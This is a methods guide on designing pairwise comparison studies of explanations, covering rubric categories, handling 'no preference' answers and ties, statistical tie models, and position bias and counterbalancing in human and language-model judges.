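Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrik's Cube*, borrowed the idea of a marking rubric from education. They collected 26 names for qualities of explanations and similar writing, kept seven and added one of their own. Three of the eight qualities concern language (grammaticality, word choice and cohesion) and five concern content (conciseness, appropriateness, coherence, plausibility and stance clarity). Annotators judge one explanation at a time and answer yes or no for each quality.

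Two of the eight qualities apply only to some explanations. Plausibility applies when the explanation offers evidence, and stance clarity, which is whether the writer's attitude comes across, applies when it tries to persuade. Limiting them this way avoids meaningless answers, such as a rating of the evidence in a text that has none.

The rubric's examples are its most useful part for other designers. Each quality comes with one acceptable and one unacceptable text, and the two usually differ in only one respect. In the pair for conciseness, the acceptable text says that an answer is correct because it "accurately reflects the sequence of events". The unacceptable text repeats the whole answer, which describes a woman explaining how to use a lawnmower and then cutting the grass.

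Galvan-Sosa and colleagues dropped clarity as a category because they found its definitions too vague, and fluency because it overlapped with grammaticality and conciseness. Researchers can still ask about clarity, but they should specify for whom the text has to be clear and what counts as unclear.

The rubric has two drawbacks for a comparison study. An explanation can count as coherent only if it is cohesive, meaning that words such as "because" and "therefore" link its ideas properly. Any explanation that fails on cohesion therefore fails on coherence too, so the two results are not independent. More seriously, the rubric leaves out truth by design. It counts an explanation as plausible if the evidence fits human reasoning and general knowledge, and the false explanation of stale bread would probably pass.

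In the rubric's own trial, the explanations that language models wrote failed mainly on conciseness, while those by people failed mainly on coherence.

### Which qualities predict preference

A designer might choose categories by asking which qualities people already prefer in explanations, rather than starting from a theory of good explanations. Li and colleagues collected twelve qualities from earlier research: faithfulness, hallucination, repetition, informativeness, plausibility, self-consistency, source consistency, grammar, arithmetic accuracy, conciseness, completeness and correctness. They scored explanations on all twelve and trained a statistical model to predict from the scores which explanation people had preferred. They measured how much each quality contributed to the predictions.

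Li and colleagues took the preferences from two public collections in which people had compared chatbot responses. They selected 1,367 questions on mathematics and logic from Chatbot Arena and took 80 questions from MT-Bench. Three language models scored the explanations, and the three first authors scored a random sample. That gave eight lists of the five strongest predictors, one for each combination of collection and source of scores. Correctness is on all eight lists, completeness on seven and plausibility on five.

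The direction of an effect was less stable. On MT-Bench, conciseness made an explanation more likely to win when Gemini did the scoring and less likely when GPT-4o did. The preferences were the same in both cases, so the two models must have scored conciseness differently. The human scores are not a reliable standard either, because the researchers did not measure how closely the three authors' scores agreed. All the questions were about mathematics and logic, where correctness may matter more than in, for example, an explanation of a poem.

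A quality that people tend to overlook may need its own question on the sheet more than a quality they already reward, so predicting preference is not enough to justify including a quality. Plausibility, for example, is a strong predictor partly because it is close to what a preference already measures.

Some of the twelve definitions would also be hard to use on a comparison sheet. Faithfulness covers support from either the model's actual computation or the evidence provided. These are different things, and annotators cannot see the computation. "Hallucination" and "repetition" are faults, so it is unclear what "better" means for them. Li and colleagues had to tell the scoring models that the top score always meant "best", even for those two. A comparison sheet could avoid this by asking which explanation repeats itself less.

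Scoring each quality separately showed differences that an overall ranking hides. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1, all released by 2023, generally ranked highest, but Claude did poorly on repetition. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic accuracy and self-consistency.

### The same name for different things

A designer who borrows a category from an earlier study can't assume that its name has a settled meaning. *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (Howcroft, Belz and colleagues, 2020) analysed 165 papers from 2000 to 2019 on computer-generated text. The papers used 204 names for 71 distinct qualities. "Fluency" had 15 different meanings, "readability" ten and "clarity" four. Fluency meant grammatical correctness in one study and resemblance to human writing in another.

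Just over half of the papers that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed defined none of the qualities they evaluated, and for 311 of the 478 evaluations, the papers omitted the question put to annotators. Howcroft and colleagues also found fifty cases where the question combined several qualities, as in "how grammatical and readable is this text?" Two annotators may answer a question like that differently just because one cares more about grammar.

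The survey's exact counts may be unreliable, because in trials of their method the researchers agreed poorly about which quality a paper had evaluated (Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.12 and 0.25). They improved their instructions afterwards, but the difficulty experts had with the task supports their main point. The survey also covers generated text of all kinds, not explanations in particular.

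Studies still use evaluation terms inconsistently. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *Standard Quality Criteria Derived from Current NLP Evaluations for Guiding Evaluation Design*, cite three papers from 2020 that evaluated "fluency". One gave no further definition, one used the term for grammar, and one used it for grammar and correct logic together. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) also describes the terminology as varying considerably from study to study.

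Belz and colleagues drew up 114 standard definitions from surveys covering 933 evaluations. Each completes the sentence "A better system produces...", as in "texts with fewer spelling errors". This format suits comparison studies because the designer has to state what makes one explanation better than another. It also reveals qualities for which more is not always better. Simple language is an advantage in an explanation for children but may be a drawback in one for specialists. Information richness has the same problem, since a lawyer preparing a case may want every nuance while someone deciding where to store bread does not.

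### From purpose to pilot

Designers should choose categories based on what the explanation is for. Belz and colleagues suggest that designers imagine two candidate systems and ask how they would know which one produced better outputs. They describe a company that wanted short summaries of holiday accommodation. The summaries needed good language, the main selling points, no mistakes and a suitable length. The researchers who built the system turned the first three needs into five categories and controlled the length. Designers don't need to ask participants about a quality that can be held constant or counted by a computer.

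For the loaf of bread, the reader wants to know where to keep it and why. Three categories would cover that:

| Category | Question | What to use | What to ignore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Which explanation says less that is false? | The reference works on baking | Whether the statements answer the question |
| Relevance | If everything in both were true, which would better explain why the counter is the right place? | The question and answer | Mistakes and style |
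| Clarity | Which would an adult with no training in chemistry understand more easily on first reading? | The description of the reader | Mistakes and missing detail |

Supposing that everything in an explanation is true keeps a false explanation from losing on relevance as well as accuracy. The guidelines would still have to settle details such as whether one serious error outweighs two trivial ones. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, notes that vague categories can lower agreement and make results harder to reproduce, but that well-specified ones cost more to use. This is a good reason to have few categories and define them well.

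Two to four categories will usually be enough. In *RankME*, agreement on naturalness and quality nearly vanished under most methods when annotators judged three categories in one task. The number of pairs of categories to check for overlap also grows quickly, from three pairs with three categories to ten with five and 66 with twelve. More categories also create more chances for a win by luck, which the analysis has to correct for. If the study's purpose requires more, the designer can assign different categories to different annotators, so that no one person's impression influences the judgments on all of them.

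Whether and where to add an overall question depends on which result matters most. Putting it last prevents an early overall judgment from influencing the category answers, but the categories may then influence the overall judgment. In Hosking and colleagues' experiment, one group checked for a list of errors and then gave an overall score. Almost every type of error was more closely related to these scores than to the scores from people who had never seen the list. The researchers conclude that the list had primed the annotators. Some of the difference would have arisen without priming, because only the first set of scores came from the same people who reported the errors.

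The cleanest solution is to ask the overall question to separate annotators who never see the categories. If one group has to answer both the overall question and the category questions, whichever provides the main result should come first.

A pilot then shows whether annotators can tell the categories apart, but designers often skip this step. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of work on computer-generated creative writing, found that none of the evaluation set-ups in the papers it covered had been tested beforehand. Wiegreffe and colleagues, by contrast, went through three or four versions of their form, stopping when agreement no longer improved.

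Suppose annotators in a pilot compare 50 pairs on relevance and on-pointedness, and pick a winner every time:

| | A wins on on-pointedness | B wins on on-pointedness |
|---|---|---|
| **A wins on relevance** | 38 | 2 |
| **B wins on relevance** | 2 | 8 |

The two answers match on 46 pairs, or 92%. That looks like near-total overlap, but system A wins 80% of the pairs on each category, so even unrelated answers would match fairly often:

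0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, or 68%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Like Krippendorff's alpha, it is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect. Here it is (0.92 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.75, which is still high.

Kappa may be high because the definitions overlap, because of the halo effect, or because system A really is better on both categories. To find out which, the designer can include a few pairs in the pilot whose known winner differs between the categories, such as the two explanations of "vehicle". For accuracy and relevance, a false explanation of stale bread could appear next to a correct account of why onions make people cry. The onion text should win on accuracy and lose on relevance. Annotators must be able to recognise the falsehood or look it up, or their answers will reflect what they know about bread.

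If annotators give the right pair of answers on, say, nine of ten planted pairs, they can tell the categories apart, and the 92% match probably reflects a system that is better at both. If they get only three right, the designer should rewrite the definitions and run the pilot again. If that doesn't help, the designer should merge the two categories.

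## Forced choice or a no-preference answer

After choosing the categories, the designer decides which answers annotators may give. In a forced choice, the annotator must pick one of the two explanations. ASTM, a standards body whose methods include taste tests, requires people to choose in this format even if they must pick at random. A three-answer format adds "no preference", also called a tie. The legal scholars who compared GPT-4's explanations could answer "no preference".

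In a graded format, annotators report how strong their preference is, for example by choosing one of five answers that run from "Explanation 1 is much better" through "about the same" to "Explanation 2 is much better". Grades separate slight preferences from strong ones, but they bring back a problem with rating scales, because one annotator may choose "much better" where another with the same preference chooses "slightly better". If annotators use the grades too differently, the designer can merge them into three answers afterwards.

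The last common format, which Wiegreffe and colleagues used, splits the tie into "both good" and "both bad". An annotator who thinks both explanations are bad, but one is less bad, then has two right answers. Asking separately whether each explanation is acceptable, as on the bread sheet, avoids this.

### What a tie can mean

Four annotators could have four different reasons for answering "no preference" when asked which of the two bread explanations is clearer. The first finds them equally clear. The second thinks that A is in a better order but B uses simpler words, and can't say which matters more. The third can't tell whether "retrogradation" would put off an ordinary reader. The fourth has barely read either text and wants to move on.

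A designer would want to respond differently to each of these kinds of tie. A tie between two equally clear explanations is a real result. Strengths that cancel out suggest that the category is too broad, and an annotator who can't tell may need more knowledge or more time. Ties from lack of effort should not be in the data.

To tell whether an annotator finds two explanations equally good or sees different strengths that cancel out, a researcher can improve one explanation slightly, perhaps by cutting a redundant phrase, and ask again. An annotator who found the two exactly equal should now prefer the improved one, while an annotator torn between the better order of one and the better vocabulary of the other will probably still be torn.

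In taste tests, "no preference" can come both from people who notice a difference but don't care about it and from people who notice no difference. Lam, King and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, had 90 consumers compare two kinds of potato chips and two fruit drinks. In one version of the test, people tasted three samples, two of which were the same. Those who had no preference then answered a question that tested whether they could tell the samples apart. Some could and some couldn't, although a few of the successes may have been lucky guesses.

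Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, make a similar distinction for language models that compare answers in place of human annotators. They regard a tie as correct when two answers have the same content, as reasonable when people also find the pair hard to separate, and as a loss when people agree that one answer is better. To create cases of the last kind, they built 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out or weakened a necessary step in the reasoning. Two people checked the pairs, and both preferred the complete answer in 91. In another 100 pairs, one answer was only slightly more specific, and both preferred it in just one pair.

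### How the instruction sets the threshold

Annotators rarely find two explanations exactly equal, so in practice "no preference" means that the difference seemed too small to count. The wording of the instruction affects how small a difference annotators will disregard. "Mark an explanation only if it is clearly better" will produce more ties than "mark whichever seems better, even slightly".

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose system A's explanations are better by half a unit on some quality scale. The annotator perceives this difference plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of one unit, and answers "no preference" whenever the perceived difference, in either direction, is smaller than a threshold. The last column gives A's share of decisive judgments, which are those that pick one of the two explanations.

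| Instruction | Threshold | A better | No preference | B better | A's share of decisive judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose | 0 | 69% | 0% | 31% | 69% |
| Choose if you see a difference | 0.5 | 50% | 34% | 16% | 76% |
| Choose only if one is clearly better | 1 | 31% | 62% | 7% | 82% |

The systems are the same in every row, but A's share rises from 69% to 82% solely because the wording of the instruction changes. This figure can't be compared between studies that worded the instruction differently, and readers can't interpret it if the report omits the wording.

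Zhao, Wang and Chen observed a threshold moving when they gave language models five increasingly strict instructions meant to stop them from favouring answers that merely displayed citations. When the two answers differed slightly and the less specific one had the citations, GPT-5.5 chose it 50.5% of the time under the plainest instruction and never under the strictest. But strict instructions, even before the strictest one, also made the models declare ties on pairs where people had agreed that one answer was better.

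The models still chose a correct answer over a wrong one at least 93% of the time, so a test that used only obvious errors would have missed the problem. Human annotators may be less sensitive to wording than language models are. A designer can check this by including some pairs with a moderate, agreed difference in the pilot and counting how many of them annotators rate as ties.

### What forced choice gains and loses

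The main argument for forced choice is that it recovers weak leanings. In the model above, 34% of judgments become ties at the middle threshold. When annotators have to choose, those judgments split 19 to 15 in A's favour, so they contain some information.

Weak leanings are also very noisy. A common test statistic ignores ties and divides the difference between wins and losses by the square root of their sum. With 100 judgments, it is 3.8 under forced choice and 4.2 at the middle threshold, so recovering the weak leanings slightly weakens the evidence for A in this example. If annotators have no leaning, forced choice produces guesses, or position bias if they click the same side whenever they are unsure.

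Some studies need a winner for every pair. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected preferences between long research reports to train a model with a method that required a preferred and a rejected report. At least three experts judged each pair, and they could not declare a tie. When a report was better in some ways and worse in others, the experts prioritized how well it met the reader's need, then its usefulness, completeness and coherence. They also wrote the main reason for each choice and could record their confidence as low, medium or high.

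In pilot studies, Lv and colleagues found that when ties were allowed, they were concentrated on borderline pairs, which became the noisiest part of the data. But borderline pairs are where people should choose ties, and removing the option doesn't make those pairs easier to judge. Three forced choices always produce a majority, even if all three people are guessing, and three guessers will all agree a quarter of the time. The confidence rating is a better safeguard, because Lv and colleagues used it to find doubtful pairs and have them judged again.

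Other researchers allow ties so that annotators don't have to invent a preference. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) allowed them for this reason in *TIT-Score*, where 15 annotators compared images that models had generated from long descriptions. Ruiz-Capillas, Herrero and colleagues (2021) also recommend a no-preference option in their review of taste testing, *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development*, because it makes results easier to interpret.

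The drawback of a no-preference option is that annotators use it at very different rates. Among the 15 specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study of Chinese paintings, the share of ties ranged from 0% to 25.7%. If each specialist had judged 100 pairs and the researchers had dropped the ties, the specialist who never declared a tie would have contributed 100 judgments and the one who declared the most would have contributed about 74. The first would have had about a third more influence on the result.

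Specialists who declared more ties also agreed less with the consensus, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. They may be right, but a ranking built from many ties could match the consensus less well even if every tie were justified, as could one built from tied scores. Some specialists may also have declared more ties because the genre they judged had more paintings of similar quality.

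A two-step question keeps most of the benefits of both formats. The annotator first chooses Explanation 1, Explanation 2 or no preference. Anyone who answers "no preference" then says which explanation they would pick if they had to, and whether the two were equally good, had different strengths or were too hard to judge. The designer can analyse the first answers alone as a three-option study, or combine them with the follow-up picks to get forced-choice data. Without the follow-up, careless annotators might choose "no preference" because it would be the only answer that needs no reason.

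### Preferences between identical samples

Food researchers have measured how often people state a preference between identical samples. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003) gave more than 2,000 consumers pairs of samples that were meant to be identical. When the samples were potato chips and there was a single "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose it. The other 70% said they preferred one of the two chips. Listing the option first, second or third on the answer sheet made no significant difference.

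When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three no-preference options, the share of people who chose one of them rose to as much as 60%. A comparison sheet with "both good" and "both bad" may therefore collect more ties than a sheet with one "no preference" box, even if the explanations are the same. Korean consumers chose "no preference" less often than Americans when there was one such option. With two, the difference was significant only among Koreans who answered anonymously.

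Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that most people stated false preferences between identical samples of chips, orange juice and cookies. They attribute this to hidden demands of the test, since asking people which sample is better suggests that one of them must be. False preferences were slightly less common when the researchers inferred them from people's ratings of how much they liked each sample. They were rarest on a six-point scale, but only because two ratings are more likely to match on a scale with fewer points.

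Kim and colleagues use the identical pair as a baseline, much as a drug trial uses a placebo. If 35% of people choose each of two identical samples and 30% have no preference, the researcher would expect the same split whenever there is no difference. The researcher then compares the answers about the real pair with this split.

The method needs some adjustment for explanations, because readers can see that two texts are word for word the same. An identical pair of texts mainly catches people who aren't reading. There are two better equivalents of the identical chips:

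- **The same explanation reworded.** One person rewrites an explanation without changing its content or difficulty, and another confirms that neither version is better. The check is necessary. When Zhao, Wang and Chen had two people examine 200 pairs of naturally varied answers that were supposed to be equivalent, both accepted only 183.
- **Two explanations from one system.** The system explains the same item twice. One text may really be better than the other, but if the designer labels them at random, neither label should win overall. The share of ties shows what to expect when two systems are equally good.

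Suppose annotators have no preference in 12 of 40 judgments of reworded pairs. In 100 judgments of the real pairs, they prefer system A 45 times, prefer system B 45 times and have no preference 10 times. They chose a winner in 90% of judgments of the real pairs, compared with 70% for the reworded pairs, so they probably saw real differences, which favoured A on some items or for some people and B on others. An analyst who looked only at wins might conclude instead that nobody could tell the systems apart.

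Christensen, Ennis and colleagues (2014), in *Paired preference data with a no-preference option*, warn against trusting the baseline, which they call an identicality norm, too much. They show that an earlier statistical test gave too many false positives unless the norm came from a very large sample. In the example, the share of ties is 20 percentage points below the baseline. This difference is 4.4 standard errors if the analyst treats the 30% baseline as exact, but 2.6 after allowing for the uncertainty of estimating it from 40 judgments. Christensen and colleagues identify two tests that work well with samples of ordinary size.

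Identical pairs can also help identify people who avoid saying "no preference". Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, describe removing such people from the results. At the rate Jeon and colleagues found for chips, this would remove about 70% of the sample, including many people with valid opinions about the real pair. Lam and colleagues found that individuals' answers varied between test methods, although the group preferred the saltier chips and the sweeter drink every time. Using identical pairs to calibrate the whole study is usually safer than using them to disqualify individuals.

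### Turning ties into a win rate

Suppose annotators compare two systems on 42 items, and the newer system gets 17 wins, 10 losses and 15 ties. The analyst can report three quite different results:

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | Newer system's share |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 17 / (17 + 10) | 63% |
| Count each as half a win | (17 + 7.5) / 42 | 58% |
| Count them against the newer system | 17 / 42 | 40% |

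Dropping ties shows how often the newer system wins when annotators have a preference. Counting each tie as half a vote for each system estimates the result if annotators without a preference had tossed a coin. Counting ties against the newer system shows how often it is a definite improvement, which is the right measure if it costs more to run. The newer system's 40% on this measure is below half but still higher than the older system's 24% (10 of 42), calculated the same way. Reporting the numbers of wins, losses and ties lets readers calculate whichever share they need.

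An article in Quirk's, a market-research magazine, describes another method, which divides the ties in the same proportion as the wins and losses. Here the newer system would get about 9.4 of the 15 ties and again have 63%. But the analyst would then appear to have 42 preferences instead of 27, which makes the result look more certain than it is. The article recommends treating win, loss and tie as three separate outcomes.

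When several people judge each pair, the designer also needs a rule for combining their answers. Wang and colleagues accepted any answer given by at least 10 of their 15 annotators. Otherwise, an image won if at least eight annotators had a preference and at least 75% of those preferred it. Three senior experts settled the remaining pairs. Under these rules, an image can win by six votes to two even if the other seven annotators declare a tie. A designer who wanted only clear improvements to count would need a stricter rule.

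*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) tested the treatment of ties on visitors' votes from the Chatbot Arena website. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive judgments, the median share of ties was 11.4%. It rose to 21.1% for closely matched models, those with a preference margin (δ) of 0.1 or less. This margin is the distance between a system's share of decisive judgments and one half, so a share of 63% gives a margin of 0.13. Ties therefore reflect to some extent how closely matched the models are, but they don't show whether visitors thought the replies were equal or couldn't judge them.

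Lee then calculated the margin at the 10th percentile (only a tenth of model pairs were closer) and the number of judgments needed to detect it. According to the paper, these numbers give a 90% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (90% power). But Lee's own formula for 90% power, 2.63 divided by the square of the margin, gives different numbers. The reported numbers are closer to what 95% power would require.

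| Treatment of ties | Margin | Judgments in the paper | Formula, 90% power | Formula, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 0.133 | 186 | 149 | 184 |
| Half-votes | 0.105 | 300 | 239 | 295 |
| Count against one model | 0.093 | 385 | 304 | 376 |

Lee concludes that including ties makes differences harder to detect. When each tie counts as half a vote, this is mostly a result of how the calculation counts judgments. The figure of 149 includes only decisive judgments. The ratio of the two margins implies that about 21% of votes were ties, so a researcher would have to collect about 189 judgments to get 149 decisive ones. The figure of 239 assumes that every judgment is as variable as a win or a loss, but a tie always adds half a vote. Correcting for that reduces 239 to about 189 as well. Dropping ties and counting them as half-votes therefore provide equally strong evidence from the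 same responses, although dropping them gives the preferred option a higher percentage.

Lee's analysis of BigCodeArena, where people compare programs written by language models, drops "both bad" answers along with ordinary ties. This makes sense when the only question is which model is better, but a study of explanations should still report how often annotators thought both explanations had failed.

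### Modelling ties

Instead of converting ties into wins or losses, an analyst can use a statistical model that predicts all three answers. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system a strength. If the strengths are *a* and *b*, system A wins with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). In 1970 Roger Davidson added a term for ties:

P(A preferred) = a / (a + b + ν√(ab))

P(B preferred) = b / (a + b + ν√(ab))

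P(tie) = ν√(ab) / (a + b + ν√(ab))

ν (nu) controls how common ties are, and setting it to 0 gives the Bradley–Terry model. If A has strength 2, B has strength 1 and ν = 0.5, each fraction's denominator is 2 + 1 + 0.5 × √2, or about 3.71. The model then predicts that annotators will prefer A 54% of the time and B 27% of the time, with 19% ties. Ties are most common when the systems are equally strong, reaching 20% at this value of ν.

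An earlier model, by Rao and Kupper, builds in a threshold like the one in the example of the three instructions:

P(A preferred) = a / (a + θb)

P(B preferred) = b / (b + θa)

P(tie) = (θ² − 1)ab / [(a + θb)(b + θa)]

Here θ (theta) is at least 1, and a larger value means annotators need a bigger difference before they choose. With strengths of 2 for A and 1 for B, and θ = 1.5, the model predicts 57% for A, 25% for B and 18% ties.

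The two models make different predictions about the effect of a stricter instruction. In Davidson's model, A's share of decisive judgments stays at two-thirds however common ties are, while in Rao and Kupper's it rises from 67% with no ties to 70% when θ is 1.5 and 74% when θ is 3. A designer can check which model is more accurate by giving half the annotators in a pilot a strict instruction and the other half a lenient one, though detecting such a small change would take a large pilot.

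For the 17 wins, 10 losses and 15 ties, Davidson's model estimates that the newer system is 1.7 times as strong as the older one, with ν = 1.15. Rao and Kupper's model estimates that it is 1.48 times as strong, with θ = 2.17. If annotators had been unable to declare a tie, Davidson's model predicts that the newer system would have won 63% of comparisons, and Rao and Kupper's predicts 60%. The data can't show which model is right, because with only two systems both can fit any three counts exactly.

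When a study compares many systems, the choice of model may affect the distances between them more than their order. Zhao and colleagues scored their paintings with Davidson's model and with Elo, a rating method from chess, and tied both to the same reference scores. The two methods agreed about which painting was better in 98.5% of pairs. Without the reference scores, the average gap between the two methods' scores grew from 0.16 to 0.28 points on a five-point scale.

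A model can also account for differences in how annotators use ties. If each annotator has judged enough pairs, the analyst can estimate a separate ν or θ for each one, to avoid mistaking a reluctance to choose for a belief that the systems are equal.

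## Randomising the order and hiding the source

Position bias is a tendency to favour a text because of where or when it appears. If annotators tend to favour the text on the left, and one system's explanations usually appear there, that system gains votes that have nothing to do with its writing. The bias can arise during reading, if annotators judge the second text against the first or remember the second better. It can also arise when they answer, if annotators with no preference must choose and click the same side each time.

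### Evidence from people

The clearest experiments on how order affects people's choices did not use texts. In the three experiments in *First Is Best* (Carney and Banaji, 2012), people encountered two options one after the other. In the second, an experimenter approached 207 people at a Boston train station, placed two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard in quick succession, and let each person keep one. The researchers varied which brand came first and which side it was on. People who had to choose within about a second took the first piece 62% of the time, compared with 51% for people who had time to think.

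If order made no difference, a split as uneven as the rushed group's would occur less than 2% of the time (p < 0.02). The gap between the two groups is less certain, because with 113 rushed people and 94 unhurried ones, a gap that large would occur about 11% of the time by chance.

The other two experiments measured automatic reactions separately from stated preferences. In one, 123 people spent 30 seconds on each of two salespeople or teams. In the other, 31 people saw photographs of two violent criminals and considered which deserved parole. The option shown first did better on a timed sorting test of automatic associations, even when both options were criminals. Order made no significant difference to the preferences people stated.

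Annotators also state their preferences, usually after some thought, so these experiments suggest that order effects are a greater concern with hurried annotators than with careful ones. The results may not carry over fully to explanations, though, because a comparison sheet shows both options side by side and reading an explanation takes longer than looking at a piece of gum.

Direct measurements of people comparing texts are scarce and hard to interpret. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had several annotators compare each pair of chatbot responses. The second response won in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Most of that gap, 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points, came from pairs where the winner was only "slightly better", where a small bias would matter most. But the researchers could not rule out that stronger models had written more of the second responses.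 Similarly, in *PerSo* (2026), a study of persuasion, the correct answer came second in most of the items that human annotators saw, so choosing the second answer could simply show good judgment.

Watts, Gumma and colleagues tested position more directly in *PARIKSHA* (2024). Three annotators compared each pair of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages, and the researchers repeated 10% of the pairs with the order reversed. The verdict stayed the same more than 90% of the time on average. That is reassuring, but each verdict was a majority vote, so an annotator who always chose the first answer would not have changed the verdict when the other two agreed.

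*Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (2023) measured how often someone chose the same position when a pair was shown in both orders. The figure was 20% for people, about 25% for random choices and 32% for the language model Vicuna. A score below the random figure does not show that people were unbiased. Someone with firm preferences would score 0%, while someone guessing would choose the text shown first both times in a quarter of pairs and the text shown second both times in another quarter. Bias appears as a difference between those two shares, and the paper reports only the larger one for people.

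People who see the same pair twice, once in each order, might remember their earlier judgment. *FiRE* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating translations, did not test human position bias for this reason. A designer can avoid the problem by randomly assigning the two orders to different people.

### Language models are a separate case

Language models used as annotators have no memory of earlier trials, so researchers can easily test them in both orders. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues collected more than 150,000 evaluations from 15 models. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), models kept the same verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the order was swapped.

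Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, gave three models 27,734 pairs of responses that people had already compared. GPT-5.1 chose the second response 53.1% of the time, Gemini 3 Flash 52.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 61.2%. The researchers assigned the positions at random after the people had made their choices, so the response people preferred would be second about half the time however biased they were. The people's figure of almost exactly 50% is therefore not evidence that they had no position bias.

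Designers can't use results from language models to predict how biased human annotators will be, but those results suggest what to check. In *PRIMEAPE*, position bias was strongest for relevance and weakest for naturalness, so designers may want to test each category separately. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) reports more position bias when two summaries were more alike. The order of the questions may matter too. When models scored several qualities at once in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), the order of the qualities affected the scores in 58 of 60 tests.

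### Coin flips and exact counterbalancing

Suppose system A wins 70% of judgments when its explanation is on the left and 50% when it is on the right. Its overall result depends on how often it appears on each side:

| A on the left | Calculation | A's overall share |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0.50 × 70% + 0.50 × 50% | 60% |
| 27 of 42 pairs | 0.64 × 70% + 0.36 × 50% | 63% |
| 80% of the time | 0.80 × 70% + 0.20 × 50% | 66% |

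The balanced estimate is 60%. The extra six points in the last row come entirely from the arrangement of the sheets.

The simplest precaution is to decide the order of each pair by an independent coin flip. Sencar and colleagues randomised the order separately for each example, and the legal-terms study also used a random order. Coin flips favour neither system on average, but the split in any one study can be uneven. With 42 pairs, it will be 27 to 15 or worse about 9% of the time. With 150 pairs, the number in each of Sencar and colleagues' comparisons, a split at least as uneven in percentage terms would occur in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

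Exact counterbalancing removes the risk that one system appears on the left more often by chance. In a study with 42 pairs, the designer draws 21 at random and puts system A on the left in those and on the right in the rest. If the study includes short and long explanations, the designer should do this separately for each length, so that A isn't mostly on the left for one and on the right for the other. The designer should also balance the sides within each annotator's share of the items. Strict alternation between left and right is also balanced, but annotators may notice the pattern and work out which explanations come from the same system.

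When two people judge each item, they can see its two explanations in opposite orders, so each item is judged in both orders without anyone judging a pair twice.

Counterbalancing stops position bias from favouring one system, but the bias still weakens the result. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) describes the extreme case, in which a language model that always takes the first text gives each system exactly half the wins. Among human annotators, suppose one judgment in five is an automatic click on the left and the other four favour A 70% of the time. With balanced order, A's share is

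0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66%.

The preference margin falls from 0.20 to 0.16. The number of judgments needed is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so the study needs about 56% more judgments.

### Testing and adjusting for position bias

Suppose annotators make 200 decisive judgments, with system A on the left in exactly half:

| | A chosen | B chosen | Left chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
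| A on the left | 68 | 32 | 68 |
| A on the right | 52 | 48 | 48 |
| Total | 120 | 80 | 116 |

Without position bias, about 100 of the 200 choices should fall on the left, however good A is. A binomial test, which treats each choice as a coin flip, gives a p-value of about 0.03 for 116 left choices, which is fairly good evidence of a bias towards the left.

A small study can easily miss a bias of this size. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini compared pairs of responses, and the first response won on 17 of 29 questions. That is 59%, slightly more than the 58% in the table, but the p-value is 0.458.

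Counting left choices is a valid test for position bias only if the order is balanced. If A wins 70% of the time on either side but appears on the left in 80% of pairs, 62% of choices will fall on the left even with no position bias. In an unbalanced study, the analyst should instead compare A's win rate on the left with its win rate on the right.

To adjust for the bias, the analyst averages those two rates. In the table, the average of 68% and 52% is 60%, the same as A's overall share, because the order was balanced. If A had won 112 of 160 judgments on the left and 20 of 40 on the right, its raw share would be 66%, but the average of its two rates would be 60%. That average would be less precise than one from a balanced order, with a standard error of 4.3 percentage points, compared with 3.4 if each order had 100 judgments and the same win rates.

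*AgentLens* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, gives formulas that separate the two effects. Let s(A,B) be the left-hand system's lead when A is on the left, and s(B,A) its lead when B is on the left:

system difference = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

order effect = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

In the table, A leads by 36 percentage points when it is on the left and by 4 when it is on the right. The system difference is the average of these leads, 20 points in A's favour. The order effect is half the difference between them, 16 points in favour of the left.

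Some annotators favour the left option and others the right, and these biases can cancel out in the overall totals. In *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016), 346 crowdworkers compared 8,000 pairs of texts and said which was harder to read. Two statistical methods identified the same six annotators as biased, four towards the left and two towards the right. One chose the left 19 times and the right 3 times, while another chose the left 4 times and the right 19 times. Together, the six chose the left 63 times and the right 52 times, which would not look suspicious.

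An analyst should therefore look at each annotator's counts, but not draw strong conclusions from only a few choices. One of the six had made only five choices, all on the left. Five choices by an unbiased annotator would all fall on the same side about one time in 16.

### Hiding which system wrote what

Annotators can also favour a system because they recognise it. If the designer always labels one system "Model X", an annotator who likes its first few explanations may judge the later ones more generously. The designer should use neutral labels such as "Explanation 1" and "Explanation 2" and reassign them for each item. File names and spreadsheet columns must not reveal the systems either, so the key that matches explanations to systems should be in a separate file.

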